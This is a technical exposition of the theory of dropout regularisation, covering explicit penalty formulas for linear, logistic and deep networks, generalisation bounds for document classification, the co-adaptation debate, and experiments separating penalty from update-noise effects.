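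To see which weights it discourages, Wager and colleagues expand $A$ to second order around $s_i$. The first-order term vanishes, leaving half the curvature of $A$ times the variance of the score. For logistic regression the curvature is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, so

$$P(\beta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\sum_j \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2\beta_j^2.$$

The paper's formula for the variance has a stray factor of one half, but its formula for the penalty is correct. The approximation was accurate for most of a training run on newsgroup messages and got slightly worse at the end, when the predictions became very confident.

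The penalty on a weight $\beta_j$ is large if feature $j$ is often active in examples whose predicted probability $\pi_i$ is near 1/2. At the weights that minimise the expected loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\pi_i(1-\pi_i)x_{ij}^2$ estimates a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how sharply the expected loss curves there, and so how much information the data give about each weight. Dropout therefore acts roughly like an ordinary squared penalty after rescaling each feature to make the curvature equal along every axis.

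A rare feature gets a light penalty because examples in which it is zero add nothing to the sum. This suits text, where a rare word can determine a document's topic. But since the penalty ignores labels, a rare word that matches the labels by accident is penalised just as lightly.

Wager and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation designed to favour it. Fifty useful features were each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones were always active. With 75 training examples and both regularisers tuned, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had active useful features, against 66% for a squared penalty. Over all test examples, the figures were 55% and 53%, because four in five had no active useful features and their labels could only be guessed.

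Results on real documents are more persuasive. Dropout beat the squared penalty on all six text-classification datasets, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Wager and colleagues minimised dropout's quadratic penalty directly and drew no masks, so the gain must come from the explicit penalty rather than from update noise. Because this penalty doesn't depend on labels, they could also compute it on extra unlabelled documents, which raised accuracy further on five datasets and lowered it on the sixth.

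### The exact shape of the penalty

The quadratic formula misses some odd properties of the exact penalty, which Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, worked out for logistic regression. Suppose that only one weight is non-zero and that it grows until the score $s$ on some example is large and positive. With probability $p$, dropout sets the score to 0, where $A(0) = \ln 2$. Otherwise the score becomes $s/(1-p)$, and $A$ is close to $s/(1-p)$. The penalty from this example is then about

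$$p\ln 2 + (1-p)\frac{s}{1-p} - s = p\ln 2.$$

So the penalty levels off below 0.7 however large the weight becomes, whereas a squared penalty grows without limit. The quadratic approximation underestimates the penalty at large weights and falls to zero, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ shrinks faster than $s^2$ grows. Averaged over the data, the limit is $p\ln 2$ times the share of examples in which the feature is non-zero, so the exact penalty is also smaller for rare features.

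Dropout penalises two large weights far more heavily when their contributions cancel. Consider the single input $x = (1, -1)$ with weights $(10, 10)$ and $p = 0.5$. The noiseless score is 0, but losing one feature moves it to $20$ or $-20$, each with probability 1/4. The penalty is about 4.65. Setting all weights to zero would give a total loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so $(10, 10)$ cannot minimise the dropout loss here. The weights $(20, 0)$ and $(0, 20)$ each have a penalty of at most 0.35.

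Since $(10, 10)$ lies halfway between those two points, and a convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, the penalty isn't convex. This causes no trouble for optimisation, because the whole training objective is an average of convex losses, one per mask, and is therefore convex.

Helmbold and Long suggest that dropout limits co-adaptation by heavily penalising weights that cancel each other. But when two features push the score in the same direction, raising the smaller weight from zero can lower the penalty, which encourages the model to use both features. This makes the inventors' explanation more exact, though only for one layer.

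Helmbold and Long use small artificial distributions to prove that whether dropout or the squared penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2$ works better depends on the data. They assume unlimited data, so their results concern which solutions each regulariser leads to, not how well it prevents overfitting.

- The first distribution contains the inputs $(10, -1)$, $(1.1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1.1)$, all with a positive label. Equal positive weights classify them all correctly, and the squared penalty finds a perfect classifier for any $\lambda$ up to 1/50. Dropout with $p \ge 1/3$ errs at least a third of the time. When it removes the first feature, the first two inputs push the second weight down, and the third input then ends up on the wrong side.
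- The second contains $(1, 0)$, $(-1/1000, 1)$ and $(1/10, -1)$, again all positive. The first feature needs a much larger weight than the second. Dropout with $p \le 1/2$ allows this and makes no errors, while the squared penalty with $\lambda$ between 1/100 and 1 errs at least one time in seven.

With $p = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.015$, for example, each regulariser gives perfect accuracy on one distribution and fails on the other. But a linear rule can classify both distributions perfectly, so either regulariser would succeed on both if it were weak enough.

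In a third example, one feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while a majority vote of many weaker features is always right. With $p = 0.5$ and more than 125 features, dropout puts too much weight on the single good feature and errs at least 10% of the time. A sufficiently weak squared penalty learns the majority vote and makes no errors. So even in a single layer, dropout doesn't always spread reliance over many features, despite its reputation for doing so.

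### A faster rate for long documents

None of these results establishes how quickly dropout learns from a finite sample. *Altitude Training* (Wager, Fithian and colleagues, 2014) does so for document classification, under strong assumptions about how the documents arise. A document's label determines the probability of each topic, and its topic sets an average count for every word. The actual counts are independent Poisson variables, the standard model for counts of random events. Dropout deletes each word occurrence with probability $p$.

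The title refers to athletes who train at altitude and then race at sea level. A linear classifier adds up contributions from many words, so on long documents from one topic its score is roughly normal, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If positive scores are correct, the error rate is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Deleting words multiplies both the mean and the variance by $1-p$, because the variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean. The error rate on shortened documents is therefore

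$$\tilde\varepsilon \approx \Phi\Big(-\sqrt{1-p}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\Big) \approx \varepsilon^{1-p},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on whole documents and the last step is rough. With $\mu/\sigma = 2.5$ and $p = 0.5$, a classifier that errs on 3.9% of shortened documents errs on only 0.6% of whole ones.

Turned round, the relation is $\varepsilon \approx \tilde\varepsilon^{\,1/(1-p)}$, and this improves the exponent in a standard generalisation bound. Let the excess risk be the error of the trained classifier minus that of the best linear classifier for the same dropout rate. With $d$ words in the vocabulary, $n$ documents and an average document length of at least $r$ for every topic, the excess risk is at most of order

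$$\Big(\frac{d}{n}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2(1-p)}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt r},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Without dropout the standard bound is $\sqrt{d/n}$. At $p = 0.5$ the first term becomes $d/n$, so a hundred times as many documents reduce it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The second term is the error of the normal approximation, and only longer documents reduce it.

The theorem also requires that the signal be spread over many words, that there be finitely many topics (none of them very rare or ambiguous), and that a linear rule separate the topics well even on shortened documents. It applies to the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy training data. That classifier is generally hard to compute, and the experiments use logistic regression instead. More importantly, the theorem improves only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that dropout performs better.

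A small excess risk also doesn't help much if the best classifier for shortened documents is poor on whole ones. Wager, Fithian and colleagues show that if document length doesn't depend on the topic, a given set of word counts implies the same label probabilities before and after deletion, so the ideal decision boundary doesn't move. If that boundary is curved, however, the best straight approximation can differ between short and long documents, and training without dropout does better given enough data.

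Their experiments are consistent with this. On a set of 1,200 movie reviews with about 51,000 features, the error fell faster at first with higher dropout rates and then levelled off. A larger set of 25,000 reviews with about 300,000 features was still too small for training without dropout to catch up.

### How good is the full model as an average?

For a single softmax layer, the full model gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the thinned models' predictions. Baldi and Sadowski add that, for a single output, only constant functions and logistic functions (the two-class form of softmax) have this property. They also study how much the geometric mean differs from the ordinary average.

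The geometric mean can be some way from the ordinary one. If the scores 0, 2, 4 and 6 from the regression example go through a logistic unit, the average output is 0.84, while the full unit gives 0.95. Baldi and Sadowski approximate the gap by

$$\frac{V\,|1-2E|}{1-2V},$$

where $E$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the output over the masks. This gives only 0.03 here, against a true gap of 0.11. Their argument that the gap is always small drops the higher-order terms, and these matter when the masks move the score a lot.

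In a single layer, the gap doesn't change which label is chosen. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so the label with the lowest average loss over the noise also has the lowest loss without noise, as Wager, Wang and Liang note.

There is no exact result of this kind for networks with hidden layers. Baldi and Sadowski use the geometric mean at each layer in place of the ordinary mean and pass it to the next layer, so errors could build up with depth. They measured these errors on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, drawing 10,000 masks for a fixed input. The error grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. This is reassuring for trained networks of this type, but it doesn't prove that the error will always stay small.

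### Where the weights go during training

The formulas above average over masks before minimising, whereas real dropout draws a new mask for each gradient step. Clara and colleagues analyse the resulting sequence of weights in linear regression, with a small fixed learning rate $\eta$ and the gradient computed over the whole training set.

The expected weights approach the ridge solution exponentially fast, but the weights themselves usually don't settle there because individual steps keep moving them. In the small regression example, the average gradient is zero at the dropout solution $\beta = (1, 0.5)$. But when the mask keeps only the first feature, the output is 2, which is too low, and the step raises the first weight. When the mask keeps both features, the output is 4, which is too high, and the step lowers that weight by the same amount.

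With a single feature this motion disappears. Dividing the solution $(1-p)\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}$ by $1-p$ gives the least-squares weight, whose gradient over the training set is zero, and a dropped feature has no gradient. The same holds for several features if they are uncorrelated, meaning that the products $x_{ij}x_{ik}$ sum to zero over the training set for every pair. Clara and colleagues prove that if every feature is correlated with at least one other and no feature is a linear combination of the rest, extra variance of at least a constant times $\eta$ always remains.

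In this model the extra variance has no benefit. In the long run, the weights have the same mean as the ridge solution but a larger variance, so their expected squared error is higher. Averaging the weights over all steps so far removes the extra variance, and the mean squared distance to the ridge solution then falls in proportion to one over the number of steps.

*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) describes the fluctuations more fully. If the learning rate $\eta$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of training inputs, the distribution of the weights converges to the same limit from any starting point. This holds even with more features than examples, where the solution that ordinary gradient descent reaches depends on its starting point. The typical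 distance from the ridge solution is of order $\sqrt\eta$, so a learning rate four times smaller roughly halves it. For small $\eta$ the fluctuations are close to normal. Li and colleagues extend the approach to stochastic gradient descent on one fresh example at a time, and use the normal limit of the averaged weights to compute confidence intervals during training.

A small change to the algorithm removes the regularisation. Clara and colleagues consider a variant that computes the prediction and gradient with all features present, then sets random entries of the gradient to zero. If $X^\top X$ is invertible and the learning rate is small enough, the weights converge to the ordinary least squares solution, with no leftover variance. Skipping random updates is therefore not enough to regularise a linear model, and dropout produces the ridge penalty because its mask also changes the prediction.

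## What penalty does noise add in a network with hidden layers?

When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the loss is squared error, the explicit penalty has an exact formula. It resembles the one for linear regression, but training now shapes the features as well as the weights on them, which can lead to quite different solutions. For noise in earlier layers, there is an approximation that works at any depth, and in language models it recovers most of dropout's benefit. The exact penalty can behave more strangely than the approximation suggests, and can even be negative.

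### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, in which unit $j$ has output $a_j(x)$ and a vector $u_j$ of outgoing weights, one for each output of the network. Without noise the network computes $f(x) = \sum_j u_j a_j(x)$. Dropout multiplies each $a_j(x)$ by $m_j/(1-p)$, which has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. No activation function follows the mask, so the noisy output $\tilde f(x)$ has mean $f(x)$. As in linear regression, the expected squared error is the noiseless error plus the variance of the output:

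$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \tilde f(x)\|^2 = \|y - f(x)\|^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \|u_j\|^2 a_j(x)^2.$$

Averaging over the $n$ training examples gives the penalty

$$P(w) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \|u_j\|^2\,\hat a_j^2, \qquad \hat a_j^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_j(x_i)^2.$$

*Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) derives this for ReLU units. The same argument works for any activation function and any number of noise-free layers below the dropout layer.

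The penalty on each unit is a product, so training can lower it by shrinking the outgoing weights or by making the unit less active. The penalty doesn't force the incoming or outgoing weights to be small. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither the function nor the penalty. Weights can also be very large if the data barely activate the unit. For any number $C$, Arora and colleagues construct an input distribution and a one-unit network whose weight vector is longer than $C$ but whose penalty is at most 1. Their generalisation bounds based on the penalty therefore need an extra assumption about the inputs.

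For some input distributions the expected penalty does depend on the weights alone. Suppose that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, and that the features are uncorrelated with mean square 1. Then a weighted sum $\sum_i v_{ij}x_i$ has mean square $\sum_i v_{ij}^2$, and the ReLU keeps half of it. The expected penalty becomes

$$\frac12\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i,j,c} v_{ij}^2\,u_{cj}^2,$$

with one term for each path from an input $i$ through a hidden unit $j$ to an output $c$. The sum is the square of the path norm, an established measure of a network's size. A unit with incoming weights 3 and 4 and outgoing weight 2 has two paths, with products 6 and 8, so its squared path norm is $36 + 64 = 100$ and its penalty at $p = 0.5$ is 50. Images don't satisfy these conditions, since pixel values are never negative and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. There the path norm is only an analogy.

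### Linear networks: low rank or mere rescaling

The effect of training the features is clearest in a network with no activation function. Matrix factorisation, a standard method for predicting film ratings, approximates a table $M$ of users' film ratings by $\sum_{j=1}^k u_j v_j^\top$. This is a linear network with $k$ hidden units, and dropping unit $j$ removes both $u_j$ and $v_j$. If each observation is a sum of all the entries of $M$ with standard normal coefficients, the expected penalty is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j\|u_j\|^2\|v_j\|^2$.

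Many sets of factors give the same $M$, and minimising the dropout loss selects the cheapest. A sum of $k$ squares is at least the square of the sum divided by $k$, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^k\|u_j\|^2\|v_j\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac1k\Big(\sum_{j=1}^k\|u_j\|\,\|v_j\|\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac1k\,\|M\|_*^2.$$

Here $\|M\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $M$. The last step holds because each $u_jv_j^\top$ has nuclear norm $\|u_j\|\|v_j\|$, and the nuclear norm of a sum is at most the sum of the nuclear norms. With enough hidden units, some choice of factors attains the bound.

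The nuclear norm favours matrices of low rank, meaning tables that a few underlying patterns explain. Singular values of $(1, 1)$ and $(\sqrt2, 0)$ have the same sum of squares, but the second pair has the smaller sum, 1.41 instead of 2. If a model treats every entry of $M$ as a separate weight and applies dropout to those weights, the penalty is the sum of squares, which is the same for both pairs. The same noise on the same data therefore has a different effect depending on whether the model represents $M$ as a product or as separate weights.

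Arora and colleagues tested dropout on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. Each observation is one entry of the ratings matrix, and the penalty is a weighted version of the nuclear norm. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test ratings.

| Hidden units | No dropout, final | No dropout, best moment in training | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8041 | 0.7938 | 0.7805 | 0.8186 |
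| 190 | 0.8473 | 0.7844 | 0.8069 | 0.7720 |

Without dropout, the wider model overfits more by the end of training. Stopping training at the best moment prevents most of this extra overfitting, and dropout at a suitable rate does slightly better than early stopping. The suitable rate rises with width, from 0.1 to 0.4, which fits the factor $1/k$ in the penalty. Between those rates, $p/(1-p)$ grows sixfold while the width grows 6.3-fold. The close agreement is partly luck, since the experiment covered only four dropout rates.

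A deep linear network with a single output is a much less interesting case. It computes $\beta^\top x$ for some vector $\beta$, however many layers it has. With one hidden layer of $k$ units, the cheapest way to produce a given $\beta$ is to make all the units copies of one another, so each carries $1/k$ of the prediction. The penalty is then $\nu\,\frac1n\sum_i(\beta^\top x_i)^2$ with $\nu = \frac{p}{(1-p)k}$. More layers change only the constant $\nu$. Training therefore minimises

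$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \beta^\top x_i)^2 + \nu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\beta^\top x_i)^2,$$

and setting the gradient to zero gives $(1+\nu)\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\beta = \sum_i x_iy_i$. (Arora and colleagues print $\nu/n$ in the preprint, but the $n$ cancels because both terms are averages.) Apart from the factor $1/(1+\nu)$, this is the ordinary least-squares solution. With 100 hidden units and $p = 0.5$, dropout shrinks every prediction by about 1% and does nothing else. Dropout on the inputs of the same model would give the ridge penalty, which treats each feature separately and can change their relative weights.

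### An approximation for any depth

Noise in an earlier layer passes through further activation functions, and the exact calculation no longer works. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, adapt the second-order expansion that Wager, Wang and Liang used for logistic regression. Let $h$ be the outputs of the layer with dropout and $\delta_j = \big(\frac{m_j}{1-p} - 1\big)h_j$ the change that the mask makes to unit $j$. For small changes,

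$$\ell(h+\delta) \approx \ell(h) + \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}\,\delta_j + \frac12\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j\,\partial h_k}\,\delta_j\delta_k.$$

Each $\delta_j$ has mean zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. The masks are independent, so the products of different units vanish too. What remains is

$$\frac12\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_j^2}.$$

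The correct variance factor is $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the dropout rate. The paper prints it as $q/(q-1)$, which would make the variance negative. The mistake comes from a sign error in the paper's definition of the noise for kept units.

The next step separates the network from the loss. If the rest of the network turns $h$ into output scores $s_c$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_j^2} = \sum_{c,d} J_{cj}H_{cd}J_{dj} + \sum_c\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_c}\frac{\partial^2 s_c}{\partial h_j^2}, \qquad J_{cj} = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_j}, \quad H_{cd} = \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial s_c\,\partial s_d}.$$

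Wei and colleagues drop the second sum, which can be negative and so makes a poor penalty. (In a ReLU network it is zero wherever the derivatives exist, because the scores are piecewise linear in $h$.) With dropout in several layers, the cross terms between layers cancel as well, and the penalties add up:

$$P(w) \approx \frac12\,\frac{p}{1-p}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_j h_j^2\sum_{c,d}J_{cj}H_{cd}J_{dj}.$$

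The squared activation $h_j^2$ appears because dropout removes a unit's whole output, so the noise is proportional to the activation. The Jacobian $J$ measures how far the scores move when unit $j$ changes. The loss Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the scores move. For a softmax output with class probabilities $\pi_c$, its diagonal entries are $\pi_c(1-\pi_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.001. Dropout therefore mainly stabilises the scores of classes whose probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. For squared loss and the last hidden layer, $H$ is twice the identity matrix and $J$ holds the outgoing weights, so the formula reduces to the exact two-layer penalty.

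The penalty is also linked to flat minima. Multiplying a unit's output by a random factor has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that factor, so the penalty measures how sharply the loss curves when those weights are scaled together.

The expansion assumes small changes, but dropout at $p = 0.4$ either deletes an output or raises it by two thirds, so experiments are needed to test whether the formula is accurate at such rates. Wei and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the roughly 890,000 words of the Penn Treebank, replacing dropout with the penalty without tuning its strength. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

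| Regulariser | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 |
| Penalty with $H$ replaced by the identity, tuned | 108.76 |
| Full penalty | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |

Without any of these, the best perplexity was around 120. In the second row, the identity replaces the loss Hessian, so the penalty stabilises the score of every word in the vocabulary equally, and about two thirds of its benefit disappears. (The paper calls 108.76 an accuracy, but it is a perplexity.) A general preference for stable outputs therefore explains only a small part of dropout's success on this task, and it matters which outputs are stable.

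The exact Hessian matters less. When Wei and colleagues replaced it by the product of the loss gradient with itself, which also gives little weight to very improbable words, the tuned penalty reached a perplexity of 84.06. Once they added simulated update noise, this version fell behind the full penalty, at 79.54 against 72.99. They attribute the remaining gap between the penalty and dropout to update noise.

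A transformer trained on WikiText-103, which has about 100 million words, had a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation, 24.12 with the penalty and 23.39 with dropout. The penalty makes training about three times slower, so it is more useful for explaining dropout than for replacing it.

### Gaussian noise and smooth functions

The same expansion works for Gaussian noise. If training adds independent noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ to every unit in layer $k$, the variance of the change no longer depends on the activation, and the factor $h_j^2$ disappears:

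$$P(w) \approx \frac12\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_k^\top H J_k\big).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries, and $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to layer $k$. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) derive this penalty for noise throughout a network in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*. They credit Chris Bishop with showing in 1995 that noise on the inputs alone amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, a family of penalties that includes ridge regression. For squared loss, the penalty is proportional to the squared slopes of the network's output.

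With multiplicative Gaussian noise, the penalty again includes the factor $h_j^2$. If the noise has variance $p/(1-p)$, its second-order penalty is identical to dropout's, which is a good explanation for why Srivastava and colleagues measured such similar errors with the two kinds of noise.

The derivation leaves a remainder of higher-order terms. In networks with six layers of 256 units, Camuto and colleagues found that the main term was larger than the remainder at initialisation, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed larger for the first 100 training steps. Those checks don't cover the rest of training. But networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise had test losses similar to those of networks trained with the noise throughout training, for example on images of house numbers.

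Camuto and colleagues' main claim is that Gaussian noise penalises high-frequency functions. A function such as $\sin(\omega x)$ has slope $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so its mean squared slope, and with it the penalty, grows with $\omega^2$. A wave with ten times the frequency and the same height gets a hundred times the penalty. They extend this to general functions with the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves. The penalty includes slopes only where there are data, so it doesn't directly restrict the network elsewhere.

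They also argue that the later layers should be smoothest. The slope of layer $k$ enters the Jacobians of all $k$ earlier noisy layers (counting the input), so the penalty contains it $k$ times. In an experiment where six-layer ReLU networks learned a sum of ten sine waves, those trained with noise had weaker high frequencies. Smoothing removes rapid variation that comes from noisy labels, but also rapid variation in the true function, so whether it is desirable depends on the task.

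### Exact results that the approximation misses

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, calculate the exact penalty for particular ReLU networks with squared loss, without using expansions. They apply dropout to both the inputs and the hidden units. Their simplest example has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with all weights equal to 1 and no biases. The input is $(1, -1)$, the target is 8 and $p = 0.5$.

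Without dropout, the inputs cancel, both hidden units output 0 and the loss is $8^2 = 64$. With dropout, the output is positive only if the mask keeps the first input and removes the second, which happens a quarter of the time. Each hidden unit then outputs 2, which doubles to 4 if the mask keeps that unit. The network's output is therefore 8 with probability 1/16, 4 with probability 2/16 and 0 otherwise, and the expected loss is

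$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot 0 + \frac{2}{16}\cdot 16 + \frac{13}{16}\cdot 64 = 54.$$

The penalty is $54 - 64 = -10$. To see how it can be negative, let $\Delta$ be the change in the network's output due to the mask. Then

$$P = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] + 2\,(f(x) - y)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

With dropout only on the last hidden layer, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = 0$ and the penalty is just the variance. In this example, the noise passes through a ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The noise therefore raises the average output from 0 to 1, closer to the target of 8, and the formula gives a penalty of $6 + 2(0 - 8)(1) = -10$.

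The formula also shows that the penalty depends on the label. For the same weights and input, a target of 0 would give a penalty of $+6$. In the previous section's logistic regression, the penalty contained no labels and was never negative. The expansion of Wei and colleagues can't reproduce this example, because both hidden units are exactly at the kink of the ReLU, where it has no derivative. Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty can be negative only if at least one weight, bias or input is negative, since otherwise every ReLU acts as a linear unit.

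They also show that the penalty can grow exponentially with depth, while the weight decay penalty grows only linearly. One example is a network with ten inputs, all equal to 1, ten units in each hidden layer and every weight equal to 0.2. Each layer of weights doubles the signal, so a network with $d$ such layers outputs $2^d$. If the target is also $2^d$, the penalty at $p = 0.5$ is the variance of the output, $4^d(1.1^d - 1)$.

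| Layers of weights | Output | Dropout penalty | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.7 million | 36.4 |

Most of this growth comes from the output itself. If the output stayed fixed, each additional hidden layer of $N$ units would multiply the mean square of the noisy output by only $1 + 1/N$, a negligible increase in a wide network. Unlike weight decay, dropout is therefore sensitive to large outputs even when every weight is small.

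The dropout loss doesn't depend on how a network divides the scale of its weights among its layers. Multiplying the weights of one layer by $c$ and dividing those of another by $c$, with matching changes to the biases, leaves the output the same under every dropout mask. The loss therefore never has an isolated minimum. Changing an input feature's unit of measurement also doesn't affect how well the best dropout solution fits, because the first-layer weights can compensate.

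Weight decay lacks both properties. For a network with one hidden layer and two training examples, Helmbold and Long prove that weight decay above a finite strength makes zero weights optimal, so the network ignores its input. This threshold depends on the scale of the inputs. In simulations with inputs rescaled by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the training error changed with weight decay but stayed about the same with dropout.

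### The dispute over co-adaptation

Dropout's inventors proposed that it stops units from relying on one another. Helmbold and Long give a counterexample with two training examples. The target output is 0 when all inputs are 0, and 1 when all inputs are 1. Positive weights fit this data easily, but with more than 18 inputs, $p = 0.5$ and wide enough hidden layers, every network that minimises the dropout loss has at least one negative weight. The same is true with two inputs.

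The negative weights cancel the noise from the input layer. With three inputs, for example, the hidden units can have incoming weights $(1, 0, 0)$, $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -1, 1)$. If the mask keeps all the inputs, each input becomes 2 and the hidden outputs are 2, 0 and 0. If the mask removes only the first input, the outputs are 0, 2 and 0. Their sum is always 2 unless the mask removes every input. Many copies of this group of units average out the noise in the hidden layers too. With $K$ inputs, the dropout loss of such a network can come close to $2^{-K}/2$, while a network without negative weights has a loss of at least $1/(36K)$. For $K = 20$, these values are about 0.0000005 and 0.0014.

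These units depend on one another, since each is active only when the inputs of the units before it are missing. Ordinary training shows a weaker tendency in the same direction. In 1,000 pairs of five-input networks, one trained with dropout and one without, the dropout network ended up with more negative weights in 584 pairs and fewer in 338.

Arora and colleagues disagree, and argue that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. Their argument starts from the two-layer penalty with a single output. The typical size of unit $j$'s contribution is $r_j = |u_j|a_j$, where $a_j$ is now the root mean square of the unit's output. The penalty is proportional to $\sum_j r_j^2$, which for a given total $\sum_j r_j$ is smallest when all the contributions are equal. For example, four units that contribute 1 each give a sum of squares of 4, whereas a single unit that contributes all 4 gives 16. Dropout thus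 discourages solutions in which a few units produce all of the output and the rest contribute nothing.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different noise and different notions of co-adaptation. Arora and colleagues apply dropout only to the hidden layer, whose masked outputs are summed linearly. Helmbold and Long's negative weights compensate for noise on the inputs, which later units can detect and correct. Their network fails Arora and colleagues' test for equal contributions, because only the first unit in each group is active on the unmasked input. That test only loosely captures the idea of co-adaptation held by dropout's inventors, which was about units correcting each other's mistakes. The safest reading is that dropout discourages reliance on a few units within the layer it acts on, but can encourage later units to jointly correct for the noise.

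### Penalties in place of dropout in transformers

Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, propose replacing dropout in transformers with penalties. A transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. In a step called attention, the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. A small feed-forward network then processes the result. The method has separate penalties for the queries, keys and values and for the two weight matrices of the feed-forward network, each with its own adjustable strength.

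Despite the name, these terms are not the explicit penalty in the sense of an average loss under noise minus the loss without it. They measure how much a mask changes an intermediate result. For the values, with inputs $x_i$ and weight matrix $W_v$, the starting point is

$$\frac12\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_v\,(x_i - m_i\odot x_i)\big\|^2.$$

Agrawal and colleagues also make a slip in the derivation. A mask removes two different features with probability $p^2$ and a single feature with probability $p$, but they use $p^2$ in both cases. This turns the expression into $\frac{p^2}{2}\sum_i\|W_vx_i\|^2$, a penalty on the size of the values themselves. It omits the variance that dominates in real dropout, where dividing by $1-p$ keeps the mean unchanged.

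The experiments compared the penalties with several forms of ordinary dropout at $p = 0.2$, over five random seeds. The table shows the best version of each approach. The video task, THUMOS14, is to find actions in film clips. It uses features from a network pretrained on one of two other datasets and is scored by mean average precision.

| Task | Ordinary dropout | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 85.45% | 86.38% |
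| CIFAR-100 images | 59.11% | 56.81% |
| Video actions, Kinetics features | 64.58% | 64.68% |
| Video actions, ActivityNet features | 55.87% | 56.51% |
| Music genres (GTZAN) | 85.00% | 85.78% |

The gains range from 0.1 to 0.9 points, and only the one on CIFAR-10 clearly exceeds the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100 the penalties do 2.3 points worse. The comparison also somewhat favours the penalties, because Agrawal and colleagues tuned the penalty strength but kept the dropout rate fixed. The value penalty works best on CIFAR-10 and video, and the key penalty works best on music.

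For the feed-forward layers, the older two-layer formula did about as well as the new penalty on CIFAR-10 (86.02% against 86.14%) but worse on video. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 47% and 61% when applied to queries, keys or values. None of the comparisons includes a transformer trained without any regulariser of this kind, so they don't show how much either approach helps.

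## Does the randomness of the updates regularise as well?

The randomness of the updates can also regularise. On two small text datasets, dropout's update noise improved a language model beyond what the explicit penalty achieved, but it gave no benefit on a dataset about fifty times larger. Theorems for small learning rates describe how noise keeps moving the weights after the training loss has reached zero, often towards flatter minima. Flatness alone doesn't guarantee a low population risk, so these theorems explain which solution noisy training tends to reach, but not why it should predict well.

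### Averaging over several masks

Wei and colleagues separated the two effects with a small change to the algorithm. Instead of one mask per example, they drew $k$ independent masks $m_1, \dots, m_k$ and averaged the gradients:

$$\hat g_k = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \nabla \ell(w; m_i), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g_k] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_m[\ell(w;m)], \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g_k) = \frac1k\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g_1).$$

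The expected loss and the explicit penalty are the same for every $k$. Increasing $k$ shrinks only the covariance of the update noise. If this noise had no effect on the solution, $k = 32$ should do as well as ordinary dropout ($k = 1$).

It did much worse. The table gives the best validation perplexity of LSTMs trained with $p = 0.4$.

| Training | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 122.16 | 144.12 |
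| Dropout, $k = 32$ | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, $k = 8$ | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Ordinary dropout, $k = 1$ | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, $k = 8$, with simulated noise | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Penalty alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Penalty with simulated noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

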